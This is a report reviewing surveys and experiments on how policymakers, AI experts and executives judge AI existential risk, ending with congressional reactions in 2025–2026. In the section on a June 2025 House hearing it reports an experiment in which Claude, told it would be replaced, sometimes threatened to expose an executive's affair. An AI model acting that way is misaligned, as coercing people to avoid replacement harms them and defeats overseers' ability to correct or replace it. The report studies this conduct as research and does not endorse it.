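A third group of experts appears hardly worried about extinction. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a University College London (UCL) team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. Only 3.4% were about existential risk and 4.0% about aligning or controlling AI. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

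The survey is good evidence of which risks researchers think of first, which matters for what they work on and talk about, but not of how likely they think extinction is. It therefore can't establish Karanam's conclusion that researchers are mostly not concerned about the existential threat. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction may still worry most about fraud that is happening now. When Field asked directly, most of his respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The survey's categories may also hide some catastrophes, since the team would presumably have counted an answer about terrorists designing a pathogen with AI as malicious use.

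### Business executives and the risk to their own companies

Surveys of business executives, the leaders of companies that do not build AI, mostly concern a different kind of danger. The Conference Board, an American business research group, examines the annual reports of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US-listed firms. Its *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72% of them described AI as a material risk, up from 12% in 2023. A later count raised the 2025 figure to 83%, according to *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), a Conference Board announcement reproduced by PR Newswire.

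Companies write these reports for investors and list things that could harm the company, so the rise from 12% to 83% in two years does not necessarily mean that executives take the risk of extinction more seriously. According to Carrier Management (2025), 38% of the firms mentioned damage to their reputation, for instance from a failed AI project or a mistake by a customer-facing tool, and 20% mentioned cybersecurity. Lawyers also have good reason to include a risk that competitors have included, because shareholders may sue over an omission.

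Chief executives' own answers have the same limitation. In early February 2026, the Conference Board and the Business Council, an association of chief executives, polled 142 chief executives. Axios' *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now* (2026) reports that 60% named AI or new technology as a top risk to their industry, up from 53% a quarter earlier, making it the most commonly named risk. Their overall confidence rose by 11 points in the same quarter. More than a third planned to spend more on equipment, which they probably would not do if they had just come to expect a global catastrophe.

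There is less evidence that boards have added directors who understand AI. The Conference Board's *From Principles to Practice* (2026) reports that between 2021 and 2025, the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed expertise in technology rose from 20% to 51%, while the share with expertise in AI rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026), which uses a different dataset from June 2026, counts about a fifth of S&P 500 non-executive directors as having AI skills. Some directors may have gained these skills in the few months between the two counts, but a difference this large must come mostly from what each dataset counts as a skill.

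The Society for Corporate Governance's *AI governance from principles to practices* (2026) summarises another part of the Conference Board's work, a survey of 130 executives, of whom 23% rated their boards as highly AI literate. Boards mostly learn about AI in regular meetings (67%) and from briefings by managers or experts (49%). Directors are supposed to supervise managers, but a board that relies on managers for information about AI has to judge their plans using information they supplied.

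Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 board members in March 2026. In BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026), 75% of board members said they understood AI at least as well as their peers. But more than a third of chief executives thought their boards overestimate what AI can replace, nearly 40% said boards lack an informed view of how AI is changing growth strategy, and about 60% thought their boards were rushing. BCG did not match board members with the chief executives of their own companies, so both groups could be right about different boards.

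BCG sells advice on adopting AI, and it benefits if directors feel that they know too little. In one heading, it claims that limited understanding leads to "FOMO" (fear of missing out). It reports that directors who were uncertain of their AI knowledge more often thought their companies were moving too slowly. This claim deserves particular caution because apparently only 2% of directors, or five or six people, described themselves as uncertain. The percentages in BCG's chart for this group are 40, 40 and 20, which is consistent with a group of five.

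Business executives have been asked about the risk to the world at least once. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported a poll of 119 chief executives at an invitation-only Yale summit in June 2023. In the poll, 34% said that AI could destroy humanity within ten years, 8% said within five, and 58% said that this could never happen. These answers add up to 100%, so the poll probably did not offer a period longer than ten years. The 2026 polls did not repeat the question, so they can't show whether chief executives have changed their minds.

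None of these surveys sampled technology executives as a group either. Evidence about their beliefs comes mainly from public statements, like Amodei's essay, and from claims by people such as Coxon about what executives say in private.

### The surveys side by side

| Source | Who answered | When | Question, as reported | Answer | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 US national security practitioners | April–July 2026 | When will AI have human-level intelligence in all domains? | 63% said by 2032 | IST, with Future of Life Institute support |
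| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | As above | As above | How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33% | As above |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | As above | As above | How likely is AI to cause more than 10 million deaths before 2050? | 26% said at least 10% | As above |
| Povaddo | 301 policy professionals | January 2026 | Does AI pose an existential threat to humanity? | Yes: 41% in the US, 29% in the EU | Povaddo |
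| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts | Late 2025 | How likely is each of 24 risks to cause a catastrophe (such as 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses) by late 2030? | At least 10% for 18 risks | Commonwealth Bank of Australia |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Panel of AI experts | May–June 2026 | How likely is AI to kill over 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2050? | Median 1% if progress is slow, 5% if rapid | Not stated |
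| Karanam | 3,718 AI researchers | Not stated | What worries you most about AI? | 3.4% named existential risk | Not stated |
| Axios | 142 chief executives | February 2026 | What are the top risks to your industry? | 60% named AI or new technology | Not stated |
| BCG | 274 board members | March 2026 | How well do you understand AI? | 75% said as well as their peers or better | BCG |

IST's 33% is officials' estimate of the chance that people lose control of AI, while the Forecasting Research Institute's 5% is experts' estimate of the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity. Because these are different outcomes, the figures don't show that officials are almost seven times as worried as experts.

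The two questions about mass death by 2050 allow a fairer comparison, but they still don't show which group is more worried, or by how much. Only 40% of IST's respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, so their median was below 5%. The experts' median was between 1% and 5%, depending on the pace of progress. These medians are similar, but the experts were asked about the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is 80 times IST's threshold of 10 million. IST's respondents would presumably have given lower probabilities for the higher threshold, and might have turned out to be less worried than the experts.

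A survey that collects only one overall probability from each person can also make people seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is when they disagree only about how fast it will progress. For example, two officials might both accept the experts' estimates of 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If one thinks the two futures are equally likely, her overall estimate is 3%. If the other is 90% sure of rapid progress, his is 4.6%.

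The people who completed IST's survey may well have been more interested in AI than the invitees who did not, who made up about two-thirds of the total. The groups of officials and experts also overlap. The IST survey's lead author is a listed co-author of the MIT study, and many of that study's authors served on its expert panel. Two of the IST report's four authors work for the Forecasting Research Institute.

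Summaries can also misstate a report's figures. Respondents to IST's survey gave a median probability of 33% that people would lose control of AI, but IST's own announcement said that 33% of respondents expected this. Carrier Management described a rise *from* 12% of companies as a rise *of* nearly 12%. A busy official is more likely to see one of these summaries than the original report.

### Experts as a yardstick

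Even a survey that asked officials and experts the same questions would not settle who was mistaken, because experts disagree too much to provide a single view to compare the officials with. An official could find experts to support almost any position. Two expert panels, asked within about six months of each other, gave similar probabilities to disasters of very different sizes. In the UCL survey, more researchers said hype was their greatest worry (5.1%) than said extinction was.

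Experts have also made some of the same mistakes, such as underestimating how fast AI would progress. The experts whom Chatham House consulted in March 2022 helped to produce its paper rejecting the idea that AI is intelligent. An official who had told them that a general-purpose chatbot would soon transform the debate would have seemed badly informed, but would have been right within the year. In 2026 Stephanie Chan, who signed the July statement on pacing AI development, still found progress faster than she had predicted. Several of IST's respondents, most of them specialists in AI policy, wrote that they had shortened their forecasts in recent months. These examples are enough to make agreement with experts an unreliable test of accuracy, though they don't show how often experts underestimate progress, and some experts have surely overestimated it.

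Policymakers may forecast some questions better than AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, and one near miss would not refute a 25% forecast. Still, officials who knew the order was coming had better evidence on this question than any computer scientist on the panel.

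### Opinion and knowledge

An opinion survey records what people think, while a test of knowledge has answers that an examiner can mark right or wrong. No one today can check an answer to "How likely are we to lose control of AI?" But researchers can check whether the best available model can find and exploit a flaw in a particular piece of software without help, by running the model.

None of the surveys in the table tests what policymakers know about AI. IST asked respondents how familiar they were with various AI concepts, but people can be wrong about their own familiarity. BCG's question to directors has the same weakness, and its standard of comparison is vague, because a director can match his peers even if none of them understands AI. The Conference Board's count of directors with AI expertise depends on what companies choose to disclose.

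Some of IST's respondents complained of a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials", and others said that the policy community cannot separate companies' promotional claims from technical reality. Most often, respondents said that the national security community underestimates how fast AI is advancing. But one wrote that leaders overestimate current and near-term AI and underestimate how hard it is to build into military equipment. Testing officials could show which of these mistakes they make. If they make both, a briefing that only tells them AI is more powerful than they think would correct one and worsen the other.

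Survey answers that seem to show ignorance may instead reflect priorities. In IST's survey, 87% of respondents agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from publicly available data, but only 6% ranked this among the top three threats to national security. The institute suggests that a lack of technical expertise may partly explain the mismatch. But respondents could choose only three threats, and they may have considered biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation more important.

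IST's survey incidentally tested how well respondents handle probabilities, though not how well they understand AI. For each forecast of when AI would reach a certain level, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it happening. The years cannot get earlier as the probability rises. Two people gave them in exactly the reverse order, probably because they misread the labels, and another 17 in some other impossible order. That is about one respondent in six. Some were no doubt just careless near the end of a long questionnaire, but these errors are a reason not to treat their other probabilities as precise.

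A proper test would not be hard to design. An examiner could show officials ten tasks, ask which of them a current model can complete unaided, and then run the model. The test could also include questions about existing law, such as which models the AI Act presumes to pose systemic risk, and forecasts that can be checked within a few months. Giving the same test to AI experts and technology executives would show where each group is mistaken, which a comparison of opinions cannot do. It would not settle the argument about loss of control, because an official could answer every question correctly and still think, like the legislator's colleague, that rogue agents are ordinary software faults.

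## What experiments show about how decision-makers revise beliefs

A single survey records only what people believe at one time. To learn how people change their minds, researchers have to ask them before and after they see evidence, and preferably choose at random who sees which evidence. Without random assignment, they would be comparing officials who look for reports with officials who don't. Economists and political scientists have run several experiments of this kind with officials, mostly on subjects far removed from AI.

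### Aid officials and the Bayesian benchmark

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compared how officials update their beliefs with what Bayes' rule prescribes. They questioned 400 people at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, by video call, and at tables beside the two banks' cafeterias in Washington. Only 21% (about 84 people) were policymakers, all programme officers or mid-level ministry staff, while 40% worked for aid agencies and 39% were researchers. Vivalt and Coville chose junior officials partly because senior ones often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from such staff.

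Each respondent imagined a programme meant to raise school enrolment from 90%, such as school meals or payments to families whose children went to school. Respondents moved sliders to spread their probability over the possible effects, from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 10. They then saw results from two hypothetical studies. One result was an outlier, which the researchers randomly set two points better or two points worse than the respondent's average estimate. The results came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. (A confidence interval is a range that shows how precisely a study has measured an effect, and a narrower range means more precision.) Respondents then moved the sliders again.

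The sliders matter because the size of a correct update depends on how sure someone was to begin with. For an estimate of a quantity, Bayes' rule takes this form:

> new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)
>
> k = variance of old belief ÷ (variance of old belief + variance of study result)

Variance measures uncertainty, and k is the fraction of the gap between a person's estimate and the study's result that the person should close. Suppose an official expects a rise of 3 points, with a variance of 1, and a study finds a rise of 5. If the study's variance is also 1, then k is 1/2 and her estimate should rise to 4. If the study is less precise, with a variance of 4, then k is 1/5 and her estimate should rise only to 3.4. Someone who pays too little attention to precision will reach roughly the same estimate in both cases.

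Vivalt and Coville calculated the k that each person used and compared it with the correct one. Respondents moved further towards good news than towards bad news. Among answers with a k between −0.5 and 1.5, good news raised k by 0.17. But only 55% of answers had a k between 0 and 1, where it should be. The rest overshot the new result or moved away from it, perhaps because some people were clumsy with the sliders. Among the answers between 0 and 1, the difference was 0.08, which may be due to chance, so the evidence for a bias towards good news depends a good deal on the answers outside that range.

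Respondents also adjusted too little for the width of the confidence intervals, although this result too was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. They certainly didn't ignore the intervals. In another part of the experiment, 308 people divided money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choices. Those who saw wide intervals gave cash transfers 8.4 percentage points less than those who saw narrow ones. (The average share was 36.4%.)

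Part of the problem is probably that people don't understand confidence intervals. In a follow-up with 877 online workers, participants offered to pay more for a result with a 99% interval than for the same result with a 95% interval, although the two contain the same information. They made more sensible offers for results described by sample size.

Vivalt and Coville estimated the combined effect of the two biases by simulating a person who has both and reads six typical studies of cash transfers. This person would expect a rise of 4.5 points, slightly more than the 4.1 a Bayesian would expect. The more serious error is overconfidence, as the person's 95% range would be 2.2 points wide when it should be 3.2. People who become too sure after reading early, imprecise studies will respond too little to the better studies that come later.

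Policymakers started out more optimistic about the programmes than researchers did, and more certain, despite knowing less about them. The two groups' biases did not differ significantly, but there were so few policymakers that only a large difference would have been detected. The groups seem to have differed mainly in the information they started with, and not much in how well they updated.

It isn't obvious what counts as good news about AI. A study showing that AI systems are safe might be good news to an official in charge of getting hospitals to use them. The same study might relieve or embarrass a campaigner who has spent years warning about AI.

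### Brazilian mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that together covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. The first, at 14 conferences in 2017 and 2018, involved 764 officials, about half of them mayors. Each estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then asked how many of 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States each official would give up to see the result of a real study, chosen at random from four. Officials offered 45 tickets on average, worth about $36, and 99% offered at least one. Most saw the result regardless of their bid, so the researchers could also measure how less interested officials revised their beliefs.

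On average, officials gave about two-thirds of the weight to their previous belief and one-third to the study. But about 28% did not change their belief at all, 15% moved away from the study's result and 13% moved past it. Some of this variation comes from rounding, because officials could report their beliefs only in fairly coarse steps.

Like Vivalt and Coville, Hjort and colleagues found too little sensitivity to precision. One of the studies, from Colombia, had 1,420 participants, and another, from Jamaica, had 130. On simple assumptions, a Bayesian would have given the Colombian study about 11 times as much weight, relative to the previous belief, as the Jamaican one. The officials gave it 1.8 times as much. They did prefer large studies, and many gave statistical precision as the reason.

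The two teams disagree about whether decision-makers give extra weight to good news. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials did, or that they favoured evidence confirming what they already thought. They estimated the extra weight on good news at 0.02, with a margin of error from about −0.11 to 0.15. That rules out the larger of Vivalt and Coville's two figures (0.17) but not the smaller (0.08). In Brazil, the larger studies happened to report smaller effects, which could have hidden a preference for good news, but the researchers still found no clear preference when they analysed large and small studies separately. A slight bias towards good news is possible, but the safer finding is that decision-makers pay too little attention to precision, since this appeared in both experiments.

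The second experiment examined mayors' actions as well as their beliefs. At a convention for newly elected mayors in late 2016, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap method that several trials had shown to increase payment. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the mayors and their tax officials and reached at least one person in 81% of the municipalities.

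Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32% were using reminders. Attending the session raised this by about 10 percentage points, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from roughly zero to 21 points. Most invited mayors did not attend, so a hundred invitations led to only about four more municipalities using reminders. Still, the experiment followed one piece of evidence from a presentation to a change in what governments did, through every step at which an update can fail.

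Beliefs had changed too. Where the mayor had attended, both mayors and tax officials estimated the letters' effectiveness about a fifth more accurately, so somebody must have passed the information on to the officials. But Hjort and colleagues can't tell whether the research findings made the difference. The session also informed mayors that such letters existed and reminded them about unpaid tax, and a recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well.

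### State legislators

In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) tested whether research affects legislators' decisions to support a bill publicly. He worked for a veterans' affairs caucus in a Southern state legislature and, as he told the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, met about 75 legislators. He randomly chose which veterans' bills to brief each legislator on, and gave them nonpartisan, technical research in one-to-one meetings.

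Legislators who received a briefing on a bill were 60% more likely to cosponsor it, or publicly add their names to it. This is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 legislators would have cosponsored a bill without a briefing, 16 in 100 would with one. For one bill, the briefing pointed out a drafting flaw, and legislators who heard about it were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. This is only one bill, but it suggests that legislators were responding to what the briefing said and not just to a courteous visit.

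The briefings also widened the divide between legislators, because they persuaded those already inclined to support a bill but not those unlikely to support it. However, Zelizer measured legislators' positions, not what they learned, so the unpersuaded may have learned as much as the others but seen no advantage in signing.

Policymakers can also change their position on a policy without learning anything new about whether it would work. Butler and Nickerson, in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals in 2008 and gave a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators voted much more in line with their constituents' opinions than the others did, though the results told them nothing about whether the spending would work. An AI bill could likewise gain votes because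 legislators learn that their constituents support it, even if their beliefs about AI risk stay the same.

### From tax letters to AI

Officials' interest in evidence probably carries over to AI risk, since the Brazilian mayors gave up time they could have spent networking to hear about tax letters. Their tendency to overlook a result's precision probably carries over too, because Vivalt and Coville found it in researchers and online workers as well as officials. That tendency could do more harm with AI risk, where the evidence is thinner. For example, the most quoted figure from the Institute for Security and Technology's survey came from only 56 people, and an official who overlooks precision will treat it much like a result from 5,000.

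The finding that a short presentation can change policy is the least likely to carry over to AI risk. The presentation was about reminder letters, which researchers had tested on real taxpayers in several countries, measuring how many more of them paid. Nobody can run a trial of losing control of AI. The letters were also cheap, upset hardly anyone and brought in money, and a mayor who doubted the research could try them for a year and check the accounts. A rule that lets a regulator block the release of a frontier model could cost a company a lot of money, and its chief executive may have direct access to the president. The mayors also heard a single message at an event run by an organisation they trusted, whereas a legislator who asks about AI risk will soon find experts contradicting one another.

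But researchers can test some questions in AI policy repeatedly and at modest cost, as they can with tax letters. For example, they can check whether outside testers find dangerous abilities that a developer's own staff missed, or whether a particular network setting keeps agents in a test environment off the internet. The answers could persuade even an official who thinks AI will never have aims of its own.

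None of these experiments included technology executives. Executives run their own tests and see the results first, so a mayor's response to a briefing is a poor guide to how executives revise their beliefs.

### Emails about AI

Policymakers have to look at evidence before it can change their beliefs. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested what gets state legislators to look at material on AI. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices across the United States. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the control emails only described the think tank. The emails also differed in whether they emphasised technological competition or ethics. One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because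 of facial recognition software (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

The researchers counted who clicked on links to further material and who registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the control email, expert information raised this engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34% (about 30% in their later article). The difference between 28% and 34% is too small to show that stories work better, and Schiff and Schiff conclude only that stories work as well as expert information. Ethics attracted as much interest as competition. Like Zelizer's 60%, these are relative increases. If 30 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, 40 would have responded to a story.

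Clicks measure attention, not belief. A legislator who thinks the fear of AI is nonsense may click on a story to see what the other side is saying, and in many offices an assistant will have clicked instead. In their article, Schiff and Schiff describe the stories as "just as persuasive" as expert information, but they did not ask anyone's opinion of AI before or after, so they can't know whether the stories persuaded anyone. However, they present the original study as one about agenda setting, and attention is the right measure for that.

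Legislative offices also engaged more in states that had not yet passed laws on AI and in states with better-resourced legislatures. The second result is a problem for outreach, because the legislatures with the fewest staff presumably need outside information the most. The experiment took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, when an email about AI was more of a novelty than it is now.

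### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured beliefs about AI risk at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience questioned him for another 13. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

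In the main question, respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. Of the 89 respondents, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

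Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the gap opened during the evening. This fits Bayes' rule, since an argument should have less effect on someone who has already heard it, but it also fits the simpler explanation that newcomers are easier to impress. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most.

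There was no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to the arguments. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Others may have changed their answers because they had thought about the question for longer. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and if those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave before the second survey, the results exaggerate its effect. It would have been better to assign half the audience at random to a talk on another subject. Field's small experiment included a comparison of this kind and found no significant difference.

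The speaker was also one of the two people who analysed the results. He and Kestin acknowledge other limits of the survey, including that people who choose to attend an evening talk about a book with that title are not typical. Even before the talk, the audience's median estimate was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in a 2023 survey, although that survey did not ask respondents to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. The Harvard survey did not record whether any officials attended.

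Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which is easy to misinterpret. It compares the hypothesis that the people who changed their answers tended to raise them with the hypothesis that they were equally likely to raise or lower them. The ratio is strong evidence that estimates rose, but it doesn't indicate whether they should have.

### Four months of argument

Even if an hour can change a newcomer's views, months of discussion may not bring well-informed people closer to agreement. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together superforecasters and specialists in various threats to humanity, and gave them incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, above all about the long-run threat from AI, and that neither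 group had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree investigate their disagreement together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants, a mix of generalist forecasters and experts, who disagreed about the risk that AI poses to humanity over the next century. The two sides again converged very little. Their estimates are out of date because they predate three years of progress in AI, but the failure to converge is still informative.

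One explanation is that nobody was going to be proved wrong soon. Superforecasters earn the name by making predictions that are later checked against what happened, and a bad one counts against them. A forecast about the next century won't be checked during the forecaster's career, so little stops the forecaster from holding on to it. This would also help explain why a 45-minute talk on tax letters could achieve more than four months of argument about AI.

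Small changes in belief are also common when experts argue. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars in adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars rarely abandoned their theories, but they often came away with a better idea of where each theory applied. A debate can therefore be useful if it locates the disagreement, even if nobody changes sides.

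In the 2023 project, some of the disagreement was about timing. According to *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), an article from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. These sceptics therefore did not think AI could only ever be a harmless tool, but a chance over 1,000 years can be small in any one century. A 20% chance, spread evenly, is only about 2% per century. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director also discusses the different worldviews behind the forecasts. Those are harder to argue about, because a worldview helps to determine what a person will accept as evidence.

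Timing is the more promising of the two because new evidence about the speed of progress arrives every month. Kestin and Soares point out that AI systems became able to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters expected in 2021. Sceptics who gave low estimates because they expected slow progress should have raised them since 2023, though those with other reasons need not have. The institute could find out which reasons its sceptics had by asking the same 22 people the same questions again.

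## How legislators' public positions changed in 2025 and 2026

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave every politician in the United States new evidence about AI at the same time, so there was no control group. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that happened to span the release. It used the same questions with 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023.

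The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. Support rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The measured gap between the parties halved, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so the parties may have moved by similar amounts.

Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in any of officials' predictions about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050, including its effects on surveillance, jobs, misinformation and the chance of a great-power war. Officials seem to have become more supportive of regulation without becoming more worried about particular harms. Part of this contrast may come from the questionnaire, because everyone answered the question about regulation but each official saw only half to two-thirds of the questions about effects, which made a moderate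 change harder to detect. However, the share who expected AI's overall impact up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

The two surveys sampled different people, so they can't show whether any individual official changed their mind. The party mix does not explain the rise in support for regulation, because the 2023 sample had slightly more Republicans (59%, up from 55%), which should have lowered support. Other differences between the samples might explain the rise, as might the elections held between the surveys.

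### Congress before the summer of 2026

By mid-2025, members of both parties in Congress were talking about losing control of AI, mostly in connection with China. One example is a hearing on 25 June 2025, recorded in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the committee about an experiment with Claude, the company's AI model. Researchers had given Claude a job at a fictional company and let it read emails suggesting that an executive who was having an affair would soon replace it. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair.

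Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies look for such behaviour and publish what they find, while nobody would hear about it if it happened in a Chinese model. Dunn said he was not sure he felt a lot better. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said he was writing a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values.

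Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, thought the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. He asked whether it was risky to put data centres abroad and whether getting safety right would slow the country down. Clark denied that there was a trade-off, and compared safety research to the seat belts and airbags that help sell cars. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, said that prioritising safety too much could "absolutely" slow the country down. A member who sees AI as a race between states can therefore become much more worried about AI and end up wanting to go faster.

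Another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, said that the United States was competing with China for commercial and military advantage and that, separately, all of humanity had limited time to prepare for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He urged Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and to consider narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. Seth Moulton, a Democrat, wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions, but he also said that America had to win.

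A few senators had gone further and written bills. One, from before 2025, was sponsored by two Republicans, two Democrats and an independent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* describes it as the first detailed bill to deal only with the extreme risks of frontier models. In September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley introduced a bill to create an AI evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists one co-sponsor, a Democrat.

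By April 2026, Anthropic had announced that it was restricting access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reproduces an account of a House roundtable that month, where members of both parties brought up Mythos. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, had no faith that Congress would put sensible safeguards in place before "the house is on fire". But much of the discussion concerned other topics, including pornographic deepfakes, energy use and how a congressional district could attract AI firms.

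### The alarm of September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he had left Anthropic. Three days later, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a House Democrat, said they would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require a "kill switch" in AI systems.

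Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report, also describes Ted Cruz's reaction, which may be the most significant. Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which had received Hawley's bill a year earlier, according to WTFVote's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). "This is scary stuff," he said on television. He and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar hoped to make progress on a bill she was writing, under which developers would work with government experts to test models for nuclear and biological dangers. Such a bill has a better chance with the committee chairman's support than with the support of several dozen ordinary members.

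Not all of this was a response to Coxon. The week before Coxon's announcement, Lieu and his fellow Democrat Bill Foster met House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries to discuss a select committee on AI.

### Two counts of Congress

In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, published in November 2026, Amram (2026) tracked what members have said about existential risk. By his count, 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress have made statements that take catastrophic risk seriously. The tracker builds on an analysis from January 2026, which found only about 20 members of Congress who took AGI seriously. The difference of about 140 doesn't show how many members changed their minds, because the two counts measured different things in different groups of people.

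For the January count, Claude searched the web for every sitting member's public statements and found no substantial statement on AI from 151 of them. GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how worried they were about a risk to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China. By these scores, about 20 members took AGI seriously, and about a third of those worried mainly about losing a race to China. The analyst who ran the exercise spot-checked the scores and thought them reasonable but noisy.

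Amram also had Claude do the first round of work, and he collected posts from X as well. He then checked nearly every senator's grade and changed a few, but he checked the House less thoroughly, so the figure of 42 is more reliable than the figure of 120. Both figures count members graded A or B for their statements on catastrophic risk. A senator who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus might well earn a B without ever having mentioned AGI, but the January count of 20 would have excluded her.

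A count of this kind can rise because members are persuaded, new members replace old ones, or the scoring changes. Suppose a legislature has 100 members, and an election between two counts replaces 20 of them. The table shows the number of members rated as concerned in each count, and what the January number would have been under November's scoring.

| | January, old scoring | January, new scoring | November, new scoring |
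|---|---|---|---|
| 80 members who kept their seats | 8 | 20 | 30 |
| 20 seats that changed hands | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 24 | 40 |

The published totals are 10 and 40, and the middle column makes it possible to divide this apparent rise of 30 into three parts. The new scoring accounts for 14, because the January total would have been 24 under it. Replacement accounts for 6, because the 20 seats that changed hands went from 4 concerned members to 10. The remaining 10 come from members who kept their seats and changed what they said. This is a net figure; for example, 12 may have become concerned while 2 stopped.

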